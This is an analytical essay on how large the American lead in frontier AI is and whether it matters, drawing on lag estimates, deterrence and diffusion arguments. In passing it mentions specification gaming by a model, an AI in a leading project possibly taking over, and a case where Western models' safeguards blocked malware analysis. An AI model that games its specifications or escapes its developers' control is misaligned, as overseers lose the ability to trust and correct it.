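In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two questions that human researchers had studied but not yet published on. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. A second experiment with different software and another model produced the same kinds of failure.

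The samples are small, and Epoch AI's test used only one human invention, but a newer and broader test supports the same conclusion. In November 2026, Radar Digital's *FrontierML* reported on 25 research challenges that give agents 12 hours and access to powerful chips. All five models tested fell below the target.

Newer models are improving quickly, though. Prime Intellect, an AI company, asked models to train a small language model in fewer steps, without internet access. The starting recipe took 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Fable 5 and Opus 5 closed much more of that gap than the other models, although they used variations on known ideas. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a similar contest to train an image classifier quickly, in which Fable 5 introduced innovations while two older models mostly made marginal changes.

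The work that AI cannot do limits the overall speed-up. If AI does half the work instantly and the other half takes as long as before, research goes twice as fast. A fivefold speed-up requires AI to take over four-fifths of the work, and a 25-fold speed-up requires 96 percent. That leaves a fifth or a twenty-fifth of today's research time for everything else, including inventing methods, judging results and waiting for experiments to finish. METR, a group that tests AI models, finds that the length of software task the models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, but nobody can convert that rate into a speed-up of research as a whole. The evidence from 2026 makes some acceleration likely but does not show that a fivefold speed-up is close.

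### Dominance, deterrence and catching up

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question whether reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first would bring dominance at all. They define AGI as AI at least as good as the best people at every kind of mental work. They imagine progress as a series of capability levels. A country with AI at level 30 might dominate a country with AI at level 15, but not a country with AI at level 29. There may be no single step that gives the leader control over everyone just behind it.

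Defenders of the lasting-lead view can answer that a rival four months behind may be many levels behind if progress is fast. But a four-month lead would equal 15 levels only if the leader climbed a level every eight days. The levels are only illustrative, but the calculation shows how fast progress would have to be for this answer to work.

Nuclear weapons are another obstacle, because a country with worse AI can still threaten to retaliate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the leader would need a very large lead, gained quickly, to overcome that threat. They add that military strength depends on having many weapons, and that slow progress in robotics could stop a leader from making enough of them.

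Aschenbrenner replies that superintelligence could find submarines with better sensors, sabotage missiles with tiny drones and build thousands of interceptors. Most of this equipment would take time to invent and manufacture, and his own prediction of complete dominance assumes "a couple years of lead". He also suggests a quicker route, which is to shut down the other side's forces by hacking them. A country would have to be extremely confident that this would work, because a few surviving nuclear weapons could destroy its cities. Deterrence is therefore a strong objection to the claim that a lead of months would bring dominance, though it is weaker if the lead is years.

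A rival might also act before the leader can benefit from its lead, and this becomes more likely the more decisive the lead looks. Alexander, in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, suggests that if America were three months from getting superintelligence first, and both sides expected the winner to dominate, China might attack American data centres rather than wait. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect sabotage and possibly missile strikes for the same reason.

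Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that catching up is easier than pushing ahead. Each further improvement tends to need more computing power and data than the last, while followers can learn from the leader's models. Bostrom argues that a follower can fall too far behind to benefit, like a cyclist who has lost the shelter of the riders in front, because the leader's newest methods may not work on the follower's older systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that AI could find more efficient algorithms, which might let the leader keep pulling away.

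Neither answer helps much if the rival steals the finished model. On a five-level security scale, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum place AI companies at level two or three, whereas keeping out the best-equipped states requires level five. A thief who took the weights would close a 40-point gap as easily as an 8-point one. Aschenbrenner shares this worry and expects China to steal what it needs unless American companies greatly improve their security.

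An intelligence explosion might also leave nobody in control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a country has a decisive strategic advantage only if its leading AI systems obey it, and that very rapid progress makes this harder to ensure. Kokotajlo would not count this against his argument, which he made partly because he feared that an AI in the leading project might take over. But it does weaken the case for racing, since the country that wins might not benefit.

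### Using the lead for safety

Aschenbrenner wants a long lead partly so that the leader can give some of it up. He suggests that a developer might have to pause for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to make sure its systems are safe. A country two years ahead could do this and still be 18 months ahead. A country four months ahead would lose its whole lead four months into the pause, and a rival with its own research programme could be in front by the end.

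A developer cannot use the same months both to extend its lead and to pause. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing reduces the time for safety research at every level of capability. If a new generation of models normally arrives every six months, researchers have six months to study each one. At twice the speed they have three months, and at five times the speed about five weeks. AI could do some of that research for them, but in a close race developers would have a reason to use it to improve capabilities instead.

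Ordinary safety rules cost much less than a pause. Alexander looks at American laws and proposals that require large AI companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. He estimates that testing would cost a company about $25 million, against $25 billion to $75 billion to train a model like GPT-6. People working at AI companies told him that the full cost, including staff and delays, was probably closer to 1 percent of training costs. He adds another 1 percent for the next round of rules.

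By his estimate, the United States has ten times as much computing power as China, which is worth a lead of one to two years. If the rules added 2 percent to the cost of training, that advantage would fall to about 9.8 times, and the lead would shrink by only three to six days. If the tenfold advantage is worth only four months, which is closer to the lead that Epoch AI measured in 2026, the loss would be about one day.

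Alexander compares this with a proposal to sell China advanced American chips, which he says would cut the advantage to about two to one. By the same conversion, the sales would shorten the United States' lead of one to two years by eight to seventeen months.

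## The view that the gap is small enough to absorb

Bostrom, Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner focus on the effect of a lead inside the laboratory, where a better model helps researchers build the next one. Others focus on the organisations that use the models, and think a country can live with a gap of a few months. A hospital that needs two years to change how its staff work gains little from a model that is six months newer, and the same may be true of much of the economy. After June 2026, some Europeans went further and said that Europe should choose to live with such a gap.

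### Slow institutions

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI a transformative technology and expect models to keep improving quickly. But they think how fast people and organisations change will limit AI's effects on society more than the models' abilities will. In one of their examples, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but each drug must still go through clinical trials, which take years.

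They don't discuss the American lead, but their argument is relevant to it. Suppose trials take eight years. If a company's model is six months behind the best one and finds a drug six months later, patients get the drug after eight and a half years instead of eight. The lag matters even less if the hospitals that run trials already have a queue of promising drugs, because the new drug would have had to wait anyway.

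Kapoor and colleagues want to ease the bottleneck. They ask whether computer simulations could replace some drug testing and how regulators could work differently. If reforms cut trials from eight years to one, a six-month lag would equal half the trial time instead of a sixteenth. So having an older model matters more as institutions get better at using AI.

Two of the three had made the adoption argument a year earlier, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They argued that in fields where mistakes can kill, use lags decades behind invention. One of their examples is a tool that the medical software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. It did well in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. After such a failure, a hospital has good reason to test the next tool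 slowly.

Jeffrey Ding, who doubts that armies can field new AI in weeks, has built a theory of great powers on the difference between inventing a technology and spreading it. EIG's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* summarises his book as arguing that being the first country to develop a new technology matters less than people think. It matters more that the technology is general-purpose, meaning that many industries can use it, as they do electricity, and that the country is good at spreading it through its economy. Ding bases this on the history of Britain, the United States, Germany and Japan, according to Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025).

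Ding expects AI to be a "diffusion marathon" that lasts decades, according to a newspaper interview reposted as *China vs. USA* (2026). If the marathon takes 30 years, a constant lag of six months is less than 2 percent of it. A country that spreads AI through its economy in 20 years instead of 30 gains 10 years, far more than any lead in models has been worth so far. But Ding's theory is about long-run economic power, and it can't be used to judge whether a bank will survive the next six months if its defences are weaker than its attackers' weapons.

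The theory does not favour the follower either. The Wire China reports that Ding thinks the United States is better than China at spreading technology. Alvin Graylin's essay for the Asia Society, *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, starts from a similar premise but concludes that China is ahead. He says Chinese companies are using "good enough" AI on a huge scale while American ones pursue artificial general intelligence. His evidence includes more than 100 million daily users for ByteDance's chatbot Doubao and 700 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models. These figures are weak measures of the spread Ding describes, because a firm can download a model without changing how the firm operates.

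### Models as a commodity

Graylin also thinks models are turning into a commodity, a product that buyers choose on price because one supplier's version is about as good as another's. He says the Chinese models released around the Lunar New Year of 2026 were within a few percent of the leading American ones and cost about a tenth as much. If models are cheap and plentiful, a country gains more from using them well than from building the best one.

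David Edelman, a former White House official, makes a similar argument in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026). He says the American lead might be three, six or 18 months, depending on whom one asks, but he cares more about who can spread AI through the economy. Companies tell him privately that they are uneasy about running Chinese open models but do so anyway, because the models cost 5 percent as much as American ones and the work isn't especially complex.

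Models within a few percent of each other can still perform very differently on long tasks. Suppose one model gets each step of a task right 99 percent of the time and another 98 percent. Nobody would notice the difference on a single question. But on a 50-step task where any mistake ruins the result, the first model succeeds 61 percent of the time and the second 36 percent. The commodity argument is therefore stronger for short questions than for long jobs that an AI agent does by itself.

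Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, makes the strongest but least convincing version of the argument, that open models have already reached frontier performance. This is hard to reconcile with the browser test in which the open-weight Kimi K3 failed on all 41 flaws and the best closed models succeeded on about half. Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, treats the question as open. He sketches four possible markets, depending on whether models become interchangeable and how much it costs to build a competitive one. In two of them, models are interchangeable. In another, each generation needs more computing power and money than the last, and only the largest companies can keep up.

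In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Abiri (2025) disputes the idea that a country leading in AI can keep its lead. Abiri is responding to people who want to drop safety rules so that their country can win the AI race. They have to assume that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that rules slow developers down a lot, and that being first adds more to a country's security than rushing takes away.

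He thinks the record contradicts the first of these assumptions. The United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China, and its AI companies attracted $109 billion of private investment in 2024, compared with $9.3 billion in China. Yet during that year, the gap between the two countries' best models fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and from 24.3 to 1.6 on a test of competition mathematics.

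Abiri gives several reasons. The cost of running a model fell from $20 to 7 cents per million tokens (fragments of words) in two years, so rivals could do more with less money. Many developers published their models, and researchers took what they knew from one employer to the next. American limits on chip exports pushed Chinese developers to find more efficient methods.

The test results overstate how far the gap closed. By the end of 2024 the best models got most questions on both tests right, so their scores couldn't be far apart. Abiri's evidence shows that a rival soon gets any particular ability, which helps a user who is willing to wait. It doesn't show that the rival will ever catch up with the leader, who has improved in the meantime.

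Abiri also concedes that giving up safety rules for a year of superiority might be rational if that year let a country secure its critical infrastructure or make a breakthrough in defence. He doubts that racing achieves this. His position is close to Barczentewicz's, since both accept that the lead is temporary, but they disagree about what a country can get done in that time.

### Europe after the cutoff

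After the cutoff of June 2026, these arguments became practical advice in Europe. In *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, Jo Caudron borrows a comparison between the best models and a Ferrari. Someone running transport in Paris doesn't need a Ferrari and would do better with buses, cargo bikes and small electric cars. He says the previous model will do for the vast majority of tasks, since it impressed everybody a year ago, and that people wrongly assume a less capable model must be less useful.

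AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026), published a week after the order, expected a modest cost in the short run, which would build up only if the restrictions lasted and the gap grew much wider. Apart from some cyber defence, most work in the European economy didn't need Anthropic's two best models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the commentary considers comparable to Fable 5, was still on sale, and open models were only months behind. But the commentary says that in the long run Europe needs frontier models for security and economic competitiveness.

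Others put control ahead of quality. In *The AI cold war*, a developer decides to build on open-weight models because no government directive can revoke them. The competition economist Cristina Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, rejects the claim that frontier models are the key to all economic value. She fears that if European manufacturers tie their factories to American models, the American companies will take most of the profit. By her reasoning, having their own, somewhat worse model could be worthwhile even if nobody ever cut off access to the better one.

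### Three conditions and an example

The view that users can absorb a lag depends on three conditions:

- The task has a fixed standard, so that an opponent's better model doesn't make one's own result worse.
- Putting a model to work takes longer than the lag.
- A substitute stays available, and somebody keeps improving it.

How much the adoption condition matters depends on the task. If last winter's model already translates contracts well enough, it makes no difference whether a law firm takes a week or two years to install it. Slow adoption matters when older models can't do the task and users would benefit from every improvement.

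Suppose a group of hospitals chooses a model and then spends 18 months testing it, connecting it to patient records and training staff. If the group can't change the model during that time, the system will be 18 months behind the frontier when it launches. If a cutoff forces the group to start with a model six months older, the system will be 24 months behind at launch. The table shows the same calculation for faster deployments.

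| Time needed to deploy | Months behind the frontier, starting with the newest model | Months behind, starting with a model six months older |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 18 | 24 |
| 12 months | 12 | 18 |
| 1 month | 1 | 7 |
| 1 day | 0 | 6 |

The lag adds six months in every row, but slower deployment makes it a smaller part of the total. As the first two rows show, a group that deploys the older model in 12 months finishes at the same time as one that takes 18 months to deploy the newest. A health ministry may find it easier to cut six months of paperwork than to win a guarantee of access from Washington.

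### Switching in a day

The example assumes that the hospitals can't change models once they have started, but many users can. A service that uses a model over the internet includes the model's name in each request, so its programmers can often switch to a newer one by changing the name. Most of the 18 months goes into records, procedures and training, which have little to do with the choice of model. The hospitals could do all of that with an old model and switch to the newest one on opening day. They would then be in the bottom row of the table, where only the model's age puts them behind.

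Graylin reports that in 2025 the most popular model in Cursor, a programming tool that offers several, changed nearly every month. He takes this to mean that no developer can keep an advantage. But it also suggests that programmers switch as soon as a better model comes out, which they would have little reason to do if last month's model were good enough. Some may have switched for a lower price, however.

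The reply is weaker where a regulator or a safety team has to approve a particular model, because changing the model means repeating the tests. A hospital can replace the model that drafts its letters in an afternoon, but replacing the one that reads its scans takes longer. Military users face the same problem. Graylin says the highest level of American accreditation can take more than 12 months. The adoption argument is therefore sound where approval is tied to a particular model, but weak for the many office and software jobs where it isn't.

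Although easy switching makes a lag more damaging, it reduces the harm from a sudden cutoff. A company that can move to a better model in a day can move to a substitute just as quickly if it loses access, provided there is one.

### When there is an opponent

Slow adoption makes a lag matter less in work with a fixed standard, but it can make things worse against an opponent, who may adopt models faster. Suppose a bank takes 18 months to put a new model to work in its defences, while a criminal who stays six months behind the frontier takes a day. If the bank starts with the newest model, that model will be 18 months old when the system is running, and the criminal's will be a year newer. If a cutoff forces the bank to start with a model that is already six months old, the criminal's will be 18 months newer.

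The bank's slowness explains why access to the best model may do it little good. Using an older model may still be a problem, because the bank's slow adoption would add to that model's lag behind the frontier. Kapoor and colleagues would probably tell the bank to improve both its speed and its ability to recover from attacks. They expect highly capable models to stay widely available, including to attackers, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

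For ordinary businesses, a lag matters less than it does for the bank's defences but more than it does for a translated contract. A translation agency's customers are happy with last year's quality until a competitor offers something better for the same price. The agency then loses customers gradually, and it can win some of them back once it gets an equal model. AI Frontiers warns of this kind of damage when it says that a long exclusion from the best models could leave European industry less productive than its competitors. A few months of exclusion would be unpleasant for most firms but would put very few out of business.

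An older model is sometimes more useful for defending against an attack. CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes how Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate an attack on itself after the safeguards of leading Western models had blocked its attempts. A more advanced model's lead doesn't help a defender if the model won't analyze malicious code.

### Whether the substitute lasts

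In June 2026 users had plenty of substitutes, but the closest ones were American, and the US government could have restricted those too. Europeans would then have had to choose between open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, and models from the French company Mistral, which *The AI cold war* places well behind the state of the art. A defence ministry that refused to use Chinese models would have faced a much longer lag than a start-up willing to use them.

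Nobody can take back a downloaded copy, but the copy doesn't improve. If a user starts six months behind and never gets another model, the lag is 18 months after a year and 30 months after two. To keep the lag from growing, the user needs companies to keep releasing new weights, and those companies have reasons to stop. Graylin reports that Alibaba was debating whether to keep giving its models away or to protect its revenue. American export controls may not end the supply, since Z.ai is said to have trained GLM-5.2 entirely on Huawei's chips, as Tom's Hardware reports in *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts*.

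In *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), written three days after the order, the French AI and Digital Council says the most advanced models don't necessarily bring significant productivity gains yet, which is what Caudron would expect. But the Council fears that AI is changing from a commodity anyone can buy cheaply into a scarce resource that a few actors control. It therefore warns Europe against building only applications on the assumption that there will always be a model to run them on.

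Good-enough models can also depend on the best ones. Barczentewicz points out that frontier models often make small ones usable by generating their training data, assigning them tasks and grading the results. A user who works this way and loses access to the frontier model keeps the small ones, but loses the quickest way to improve and check them.

### Which uses can absorb a lag

The view holds best for large amounts of routine work that older models already do well, such as sorting documents, drafting letters and answering common questions. It also holds for systems whose safety approval takes longer than the lag, as long as nobody is trying to defeat them. A public authority could use open-weight models for both and lose very little.

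This view holds less well for programming, research and other work in which people notice each improvement and can switch to it at once. These users lose time and money when their model is a few months behind, and whether that is acceptable depends on what they get in return, such as a lower price or protection from a cutoff. Caffarra would accept the loss, but Barczentewicz says that anything but a frontier model would waste his time on his harder tasks.

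Few supporters of this view claim that it holds for computer security. AI Frontiers makes an exception for some cyber defence, and Edelman does so for a few "very critical but narrow" uses in national security. Kyle Chan of Brookings, who like Edelman dislikes the race metaphor, wants the United States to keep its lead in hacking ability. Barczentewicz, on the other side, concedes that the gap can be absorbed in routine work. The two sides therefore agree about most uses and differ mainly over how much a country's safety depends on the exceptions.

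If AI research speeds up, fewer users could tolerate a lag of a few months, because the same lag would then mean a much larger gap in capability. A law firm whose translation software is good enough could keep using it, but a software company that can manage with a slightly weaker model than its competitors have might not survive with a far weaker one.

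## How long the lead is

Estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight or Chinese models one to ten months behind the best American ones, with most between three and eight. Much of the spread comes from the choice of tests. All of the estimates leave out unreleased models.

### Subtracting dates

The simplest way to measure the lead is to count the days between a leading model first reaching a score and the follower's release with that score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, does this with the Progress Index, a scale that the testing company Artificial Analysis built for comparing models over time. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores 337, on November 4, 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier.

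By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days because 29 more days had passed and Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model. Neither model had changed. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until somebody publishes better weights, and then it drops. Two people who use the same method a month apart can therefore get quite different answers.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI deals with this by averaging over many days. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts models on one scale even if they have taken different tests. The blogger scaling01 (2026) explains how it works in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Each model gets one number for its capability. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, which is the capability a model needs to score 50 percent, and a slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. A statistical fit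 chooses all these numbers together so that they predict the known scores as closely as possible.

The predicted score is 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D))), where C is the model's capability, measured by its ECI, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s is the benchmark's slope. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model with an ECI of 150 would score 50 percent and one with an ECI of 158 would score 83 percent.

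In its May 2026 estimate, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months. For each day from January 1 to May 28, it took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better.

The measured lag depends a lot on how "significantly" is defined. ECI scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated the index each time. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if that model beat the older closed model in at least 5 percent of the samples, a test that favors the open-weight model. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the lag rose to six months.

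Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on April 20, 2026. It scored 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. On plain scores, Kimi K2.6 had still not caught up. But the gap is small compared with the uncertainty in either score, so the two models may count as level under the looser rule.

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the lag had averaged three months, or 7 points, since January 2023. The later gap was 8 points, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 7 to 11, so the two results are only weak evidence that the lead grew.

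### Longer lags in other tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, found a longer lag. In May 2026 it put DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI applies a simpler version of the same statistical method to individual questions instead of whole benchmarks, and it committed to its set of tests in advance.

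On CAISI's scale, a 400-point difference means the better model has ten times the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would have a 93 percent chance.

Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. That is a lag of six months. In hacking, GLM-5.2 matched a model from February 2026, which agrees with AISI's result on short hacking tasks.

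AISI had found that open-weight models from January to September 2025 lagged by 6 to 10 months in hacking. In July 2026 it put the lag at 4 to 7 months, which meant that open-weight models were catching up and defenders had less time to prepare. In October, Epoch AI used a separate hacking index and found that GLM-5.3, the top-scoring open-weight model, was 6 to 7 months behind. In September, Epoch AI had also found a lag of about seven months outside hacking, in a test of visual and spatial reasoning that used photographs of IKEA furniture during assembly.

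| Estimate | Date | Follower compared with the frontier | Tests | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Best open-weight models | General | 3 |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open-weight models | General | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
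| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 |

### Why the estimates differ

A model's lag can vary widely between scales. scaling01 put Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary ECI score. Raschka puts it 95 days behind on the Progress Index at the time its weights were released. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 percent of the Intelligence Index, and Kimi K3 is good at both. It did much worse on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where it scored below a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

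Developers can also train their models on the questions in a public benchmark, or on practice tasks that closely resemble them. This raises a model's score without improving its other work as much. Epoch AI says that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, plausibly because developers of open-weight models optimise harder for the public ones.

Across 17 benchmarks in spring 2026, open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. CAISI's results show the same pattern for a single model, DeepSeek V4. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of science questions, DeepSeek V4 scored 90 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 60.

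Developers also choose which results to publish. On DeepSeek's own benchmarks, V4 matched American models that were two months old, while CAISI found it level with models that were eight months old. Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found the model significantly weaker on PortBench than Opus 4.6, which is older than both.

The measured lead also depends on the length of the test tasks. Like GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 was further behind on AISI's simulated networks than on its short hacking tasks, and the difference was larger for DeepSeek V4. It was five months behind on the short tasks. But on a 32-step network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier even when it came out. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it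 has fewer of these tests. It also can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

A better score doesn't always make a model more useful. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) that Kimi K3 may score higher than Fable 5 on the firm's own selection of agent benchmarks. The firm's staff still prefer Fable 5 for daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better products around it.

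Some errors make the lag look too long. Testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, where a faulty set-up can lower a model's score without anybody noticing. CAISI avoided this by running the weights on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce some of the developers' results. Even so, GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. AISI says it made no special effort to get the best results from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

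CAISI also switched off some safeguards on the closed models to measure their full capabilities. Ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on, so for some legitimate security work the practical lead is smaller than the measured one.

### Open against closed, and China against the United States

CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones, while Epoch AI and Raschka compare open-weight models with closed ones. In 2026 these comparisons had similar results because the best open-weight models were mostly Chinese and China's closed models were no better. On Epoch AI's list, Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 149.1 at the end of March, and the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 three weeks later.

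If Chinese developers start to keep their best models closed, open-weight models will fall further behind while China's lag stays the same. Even now, a Chinese model can be on sale before its weights are public. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 but planned to publish the weights at the end of the month.

Users who want open weights but won't use a Chinese model are already about six months behind the closed frontier instead of three. On December 1, 2026, Amazon published the weights of Ergo, the best American open-weight model on the Progress Index. Raschka puts Ergo 177 days behind the closed frontier as of December 3, almost twice the lag of the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro.

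### Whether the lead is shrinking

Cloutier and colleagues think the gap moves in cycles. A leading developer finds a new way to improve models and jumps ahead, then the others work out what it did and catch up. The researchers found that open-weight models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview (September 2024), the first closed model in the reasoning cycle, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), the first in the agent cycle. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each cycle.

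That conclusion depends on three catch-up cycles and on which model is chosen as the starting point. GPT-5.2 came out only weeks after Opus 4.5 and scored higher on the same tests, and open-weight models took six months to match it. With GPT-5.2 as the starting point, the catch-up time fell by less than a third.

Other trends also depend on the scale used. *Prediction*, a blog post by Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, found that open-weight models' lag was shrinking towards zero on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index but stayed flat at just under five months when averaged over 18 separate benchmarks. The post's full title forecasts a frontier open-weight model on December 3, 2026. On that date, Raschka's leading open-weight model was three months behind on the Progress Index.

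Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the ECI gap at 5 points on September 1, 2026, compared with Epoch AI's average of 8 points earlier that year. The followers may have gained ground over the summer, or Mozilla may have measured just after a strong open-weight release, and we can't tell which from a single date. The record fits a lag that rises and falls by a few months much better than one that shrinks steadily to zero.

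All these figures describe past leads, so they can't be used to determine how long a leader's newest model will stay ahead. In July 2026, scaling01 tried to forecast this for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was announced on April 7 and had an estimated ECI of 161. If Moonshot kept improving at its past rate, it would reach that score in late December, 8.6 months after the announcement. The combined trend for all Chinese developers gave 11 months.

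Moonshot may have been somewhat faster than forecast. Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed Fable 5 on the Progress Index by November 4, seven months after the Mythos announcement, and by scaling01's figures Fable 5 is only about a point weaker than Mythos Preview. But Moonshot's previous model had a much shorter lag on Artificial Analysis's scales than on the ECI, so the forecast may still be right on its own scale.

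### Models that outsiders cannot use

These estimates measure the lead from the day the leader releases a model, but its own staff may have had the model for months by then. According to scaling01, Anthropic's employees could use Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026. The public got Fable 5, a model of nearly the same ability, on June 9, 105 days later. A rival that matched Fable 5 three months after its release would appear to be three months behind, even though Anthropic's own researchers had been using a model of about that ability for six and a half months.

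The rival may also use its models privately before releasing them. The true lead is therefore the public lag plus the leader's release delay, minus the rival's. If the leader waits three and a half months and the rival waits one, a public lag of three months means a true lead of five and a half. If both wait equally long, the true lead equals the public lag. scaling01 thinks American developers spend longer on safety testing, which could add a month to their true lead.

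Long delays between training and release are not new. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it in 2023. Such delays could therefore make the lead look months shorter than it is, and still not explain any recent change in it.

Epoch AI also says its estimate may be too low because its index includes only models with enough public test results, and closed developers sometimes hold back their best models for safety or commercial reasons. Nobody outside the companies knows how much this adds to the lead in a given month.

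A bank that rents a model can't use one that Anthropic keeps to itself, so the lag between public releases describes the bank's position well. The date when a developer's staff first get a model matters more for the argument that a short lead can grow, because the model can start helping with research as soon as they have it.

### From months to length of task

METR's time horizons give a rough idea of what a lag means in practice. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR estimates how long each task takes an expert, fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from that time, and finds where the curve crosses 50 percent.

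In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, for METR) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours. If a follower moves along the same path, dividing its lag in months by 3.6 gives how many doublings it is behind. A four-month lag is 1.1 doublings, so the leader's time horizon is about 2.2 times as long as the follower's. With a seven-month lag, it is about 3.8 times as long.

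The follower may still succeed at some longer tasks. Suppose a model's odds of success halve each time a task gets twice as long. A model that succeeds on 80 percent of one-hour tasks would then succeed on half of four-hour tasks. The table applies this assumption to a leader with a time horizon of 27 hours.

| Lag | Time horizon | Success on one-hour tasks | Success on 27-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
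| None | 27 hours | 96% | 50% |
| 3 months | 15 hours | 94% | 36% |
| 4 months | 12.5 hours | 93% | 32% |
| 7 months | 7 hours | 88% | 21% |
| 10 months | 4 hours | 80% | 13% |

Someone who gives a model jobs that take a skilled person one hour would hardly notice a four-month lag, since the leader fails on 4 in 100 and the follower on 7. On 27-hour jobs, the leader succeeds half the time and the follower less than a third of the time. This is one reason people who use models for different work disagree so much about the size of the gap.

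The conversion from months to task length is only as accurate as the doubling time used. Mozilla fitted a lag of 4.4 months to METR's data and concluded that closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight ones. That ratio follows from Mozilla's doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models. With METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the same lag gives a ratio of 2.3.

The conversion also assumes that a lag on one set of tests applies to another. METR doesn't measure every model, so the follower's time horizon is usually inferred from its lag on a general index. If open-weight models are weaker on long tasks, as AISI's network tests suggest, their real time horizons are shorter than those in the table.

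Long time horizons are also hard to measure. When METR (2026) updated its tests in January, it had only 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, up from 14, and its estimates for existing models changed somewhat. An estimate of 27 hours is therefore less certain than one of 27 minutes.

Most of METR's tasks involve software, and success on them is easy to check. Models do worse on work that requires judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. If neither the leader's model nor the follower's can do a job, a lead of several months gives no advantage in that job yet.

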